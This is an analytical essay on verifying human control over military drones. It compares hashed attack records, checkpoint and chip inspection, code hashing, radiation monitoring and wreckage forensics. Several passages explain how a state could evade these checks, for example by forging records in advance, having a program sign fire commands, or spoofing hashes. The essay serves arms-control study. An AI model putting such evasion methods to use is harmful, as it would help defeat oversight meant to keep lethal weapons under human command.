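A record could be false before anyone hashes it. Suppose the drone chooses the truck without human input and sends that choice to the console, where a program generates an attack command while an actor moves the controls. The state would have to produce the false record before the glass box recorded its hash, which is harder than editing a video months later, but it could prepare the deception in advance. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

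A state could also attack with a drone it never registered. Such an attack would leave no hash, but the organisation would first have to establish whose drone it was.

Weapons that destroy themselves weaken the scheme further. A missile-firing drone brings its glass box home, where inspectors can read it, but the hypothetical drone destroys its box along with itself, so both hashes come from the army's control station. Jamming can also cut the link after the operator gives the command but before the drone sends its data, leaving only half a record. Altmann lists rules for such weapons among the things still to be developed. The gap is serious because small drones that crash into their targets are among the weapons most likely to become autonomous.

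The scheme protects secrets quite well. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief who stole the database of hashes would find only gibberish. This is slightly too optimistic, because each hash comes with a time, so the thief would learn when each console attacked and how often. Revealing only part of a record also needs some preparation. If the army hashes the whole record at once, the organisation needs the whole record to check it. The army could instead hash the video, the commands and the names separately, then hash the list of results:

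seal = H(H(video), H(commands), H(names))

It could later reveal the commands and the other two hashes, and the organisation could confirm the seal without seeing the video or the names. (Names are short enough to guess and test, so the army would have to add a long random number to them first.)

Nobody can force a state to hand over a record, and a refusal would arouse suspicion without proving a violation. If records were requested at random and the state usually handed them over, its refusal to release a single embarrassing one would stand out. Random requests can also reveal a pattern of attacks made without a valid human command. If 5% of a state's recorded attacks were of this kind and the records showed it, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, by the 3/n rule. This calculation would not hold if the state forged records or used unregistered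 drones.

The scheme's main advantage is that it works regardless of the software version. An army could retrain its network every week without telling anyone, and the organisation would still check only whether a person had commanded each attack. For the same reason, the scheme cannot stop a state from secretly preparing an autonomous mode and switching it on in the first hour of a war. It also gives no evidence about how often the network misidentifies civilian vehicles.

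Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is common. He considers political will the main obstacle. The complete system still needs to be developed and tested, first in simulations and later on hardware with states' cooperation.

### Inspecting only the parts that matter

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for the think tank CSET, argues that inspectors don't need to see all of a weapon's software. A drone, for example, has subsystems for navigation, communication, sensing and firing. A state could keep most of them closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume to contain AI, and open only the "verification zones", the subsystems that AI must not control.

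In the hypothetical drone, the closed part would include the camera, the autopilot and the network. The open part would be the fuzing electronics that arm the warhead. A short program between them, the checkpoint, would decide which instructions may pass. It could let the network send target coordinates but accept only "arm" commands that carried an operator's digital signature. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code, trace the wires, and confirm that no other path led to the warhead.

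This is much more practical than searching the whole program, but the fuzing electronics must be physically separate from the main computer, or isolated from it by software that inspectors can trust. Mittelsteadt thinks many existing systems are too interconnected, so states would probably introduce the design gradually in new weapons.

The inspectors would also have to check where the drone's commands come from. A signed "arm" command proves only that a person or program used the operator's key. If a program at the ground station signs every request, the checkpoint on the drone works as designed even though no human makes the decision. The inspectors would therefore have to examine the console too, and Gubrud and Altmann's recordings would still be useful.

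Mittelsteadt also proposes looking for AI chips, which are processors designed to run neural networks. They carry out many multiplications at once, use less precise numbers and access memory quickly. If the part that fires the weapon has no such chip and no connection to one, inspectors could conclude that AI probably does not control it. This check reveals less about the weapon than reading its code does, and a software update cannot add a chip.

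However, an ordinary processor can also run a network. Suppose the drone's network needs 500 million multiplications per picture, or 5 billion per second at ten pictures a second. A processor that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and does eight small multiplications per cycle could do up to 12 billion per second. The drone would need a full second, instead of a third of a second, to see ten pictures in a row, but it could still attack. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that small drones may not need AI chips and suggests using chip inspections only as a first pass.

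Finding a chip in a weapon is little evidence that the weapon selects its own targets. A remote-controlled drone may use a chip to follow a target that its pilot selected, so inspectors would have to determine which functions the chip can control.

### Keeping the inspected code in place

An inspector who has approved a drone's checkpoint needs to know at the next visit whether it has changed. Mittelsteadt suggests storing its hash and comparing it later, or fitting a device that computes and broadcasts the hash continuously. The device must read the drone's memory directly, because software designed to deceive inspectors could repeat the old hash. In war, the broadcasts could reveal the drone's position.

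If the hash covers all the code, a lawful monthly update to the network will look like tampering each time. Mittelsteadt treats a detected change as a reason to inspect again, which would be unworkable for 400 drones updated 12 times a year. The state could instead submit each new version in advance, let inspectors examine one copy, and have them compare its hash with those of the other drones. But that would require showing them the new network or at least the code around it.

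Hashing only the checkpoint and the fuzing code avoids most of this. Engineers could retrain the network as often as they liked, and inspectors would return only if the small open part changed. CNAS mentions an even stricter method, putting code that should never change into read-only memory or a purpose-built chip. This would suit a checkpoint of a few hundred lines better than an autopilot, since technicians would have to replace the chip to correct a mistake.

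Another proposed tool is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the installed program later. According to DARPA, the best methods available when Mittelsteadt wrote took about a day to break, so a state that shared such a copy would risk revealing its secrets.

A sensor could also monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that a computer emits as it works. It would learn the usual patterns during an inspection and report unfamiliar ones. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected inserted malware more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing chips, power lines and radar jamming can change the patterns. The detection rate also does not show how often the sensor would raise a false alarm. If 1% of drones set off a false alarm each day, a fleet of 400 would produce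 four.

The sensor might also respond to the wrong changes. A network with new weights runs nearly the same instructions as before, so the sensor might not react to lawful retraining, which would be useful. But removing the operator's confirmation could change only a few instructions among billions, and the sensor could not detect them until the drone ran them. A camera driver fix unrelated to the treaty might change the pattern much more.

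CNAS points out a more dangerous false alarm. Any monitor that reports software changes would also report an innocent improvement made just before a war, and other states could mistake it for the start of a violation. Limiting the monitor to the checkpoint would make this much less likely.

### What wreckage can show

All these methods need the consent of the state that owns the weapon. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes using evidence that states cannot easily withhold. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones and lose many of them, so investigators could collect the wrecks. The essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, his longer article with Marcel Plichta on drone forensics.

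A drone's hardware may show whether it could receive commands in flight. If it couldn't, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously. Investigators would have to check for an optical fibre link as well as a radio, because some drones receive commands through a fibre that unwinds behind them. Even a drone with no receiver might have flown to fixed coordinates without choosing a target, as a cruise missile can.

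Kallenborn also treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacked autonomous capabilities, which conflicts with Mittelsteadt's point about small drones. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the chips are in each kind of drone. If 90% of autonomous drones and half of remote-controlled drones carry one, a missing chip is five times as common among remote-controlled drones (50% against 10%). If only 60% of small autonomous drones carry one, the figures are 50% and 40%, and investigators learn almost nothing from a missing chip.

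Memory that survives in the wreck could be more useful. Flight logs and video might show what the drone did, and the firmware might contain code that lets it go from tracking a target to attacking it without an operator. Such code would prove that the drone could attack by itself, but only a log of the attack could show that it did. The finding would also apply only to the software version on that drone. If the accuser recovered the wreck, the accuser could have altered the software, although a valid signature from the manufacturer would make this unlikely.

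Military drones may encrypt their memory or destroy themselves, and those that investigators recover intact are an unrepresentative sample. Jamming brings down remote-controlled drones more easily than ones that can continue alone, so the recovered drones could make autonomy look rarer than it is. *Drone Forensics*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre JAPCC, advises investigators to analyse every component of a drone system, including the remote controller, but after an attack the controller is usually behind enemy lines. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) calls drone forensics a relatively unexplored field, even though criminals also use drones.

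A weapon's behaviour can also suggest whether it is autonomous. If a drone reacts within a fifth of a second to something unexpected, or hundreds adapt to events together, human operators probably did not control each movement. But a person may have chosen the target before the software took over the steering, and a state wanting to hide autonomy could program a two-second delay. Kallenborn recommends combining such observations with intercepted orders, military doctrine and public statements.

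One kind of evidence is rarely enough, as a disputed case from Libya shows. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers. The head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used them that way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Proof that a Kargu-2 could attack autonomously would not have shown whether it had done so.

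### How the proposals compare

| Method | What it checks | When | How intrusive | Does it survive a software update? | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Whether a person commanded an attack | Months afterwards | Low until someone requests a record | Yes | Only its components, such as recording and hashing |
| Subsystem inspection | Whether AI can fire the weapon | Before use | Moderate | Only if the update leaves the open parts unchanged | Still a proposal |
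| Chip inspection | Which functions an AI chip can control | Before use | Fairly low | Yes, but the new software may not need the chip | Still a proposal |
| Hash comparison | Whether the inspected code is still there | At later visits or continuously | Low, or higher with a permanent device | Only for code outside the hash | Widely in computing |
| Radiation sensor | Whether the computer emits the usual patterns | Continuously | Needs a permanent sensor but no code | Uncertain | In malware research |
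| Wreckage analysis | Hardware, logs and sometimes software | After a drone comes down | Needs no consent | Applies only to the recovered version | Yes, to trace where components came from |
| Limits on size or payload | Features visible from outside | At any time | Low | Yes | Yes, in missile treaties |

Sealed records seem the best basis for a treaty that allows remote-controlled weapons, because they would let armies update their software freely. Inspecting the checkpoint would also help by making a secret autonomous mode harder to prepare. Examining wreckage could then reveal drones whose contents didn't match the state's records. A determined state might still evade all three checks, but it would have to keep its forged records, inspected hardware and lost drones consistent with each other.

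### Confidence-building measures and a 2026 proposal

States that cannot agree on a treaty can still reduce suspicion through confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary. Under the Vienna Document of 1990, European and North American states exchange military information every year and allow some visits and inspections. Altmann suggests similarly exchanging photographs and dimensions of remote-controlled weapons and letting observers attend exercises. States could also begin sealing their attack records before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would keep hashes of the records, and a state accused of an autonomous attack could choose to release the relevant record and have the intermediary confirm that it was authentic.

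*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that states publish how they test military AI and conduct legal reviews, though not necessarily the results. The report is about software that advises commanders, but the recommendation could also apply to weapons. A state could publish which changes to a drone lead to new tests and a new legal review. Its neighbours could not confirm that it followed these rules, but they could ask about a drone whose behaviour had obviously changed.

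These measures suit states that want to reassure each other, but a state planning a surprise attack could publish excellent procedures and ignore them. Persi Paoli and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from biological weapons, where a group of experts examined 21 possible ways to verify a ban and found that some would work better in combination. Fujimoto and Benz stress that the decades of negotiation that followed have not produced a formal verification system, partly because so many people can do the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI.

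In a 2026 paper written at an American national laboratory, Fujimoto and Benz call on AI researchers to develop verification tools. States would agree on which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors could see, and on how to protect the rest. Fujimoto and Benz also want safeguards that resist tampering and a system to monitor how much computing power states use to develop military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this.

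Monitoring computing power could help control the very large models that advise headquarters, but it would be a poor way to control the hypothetical drone. An army can train a network of 10 million weights on a few ordinary computers, and removing the operator's confirmation requires no training.
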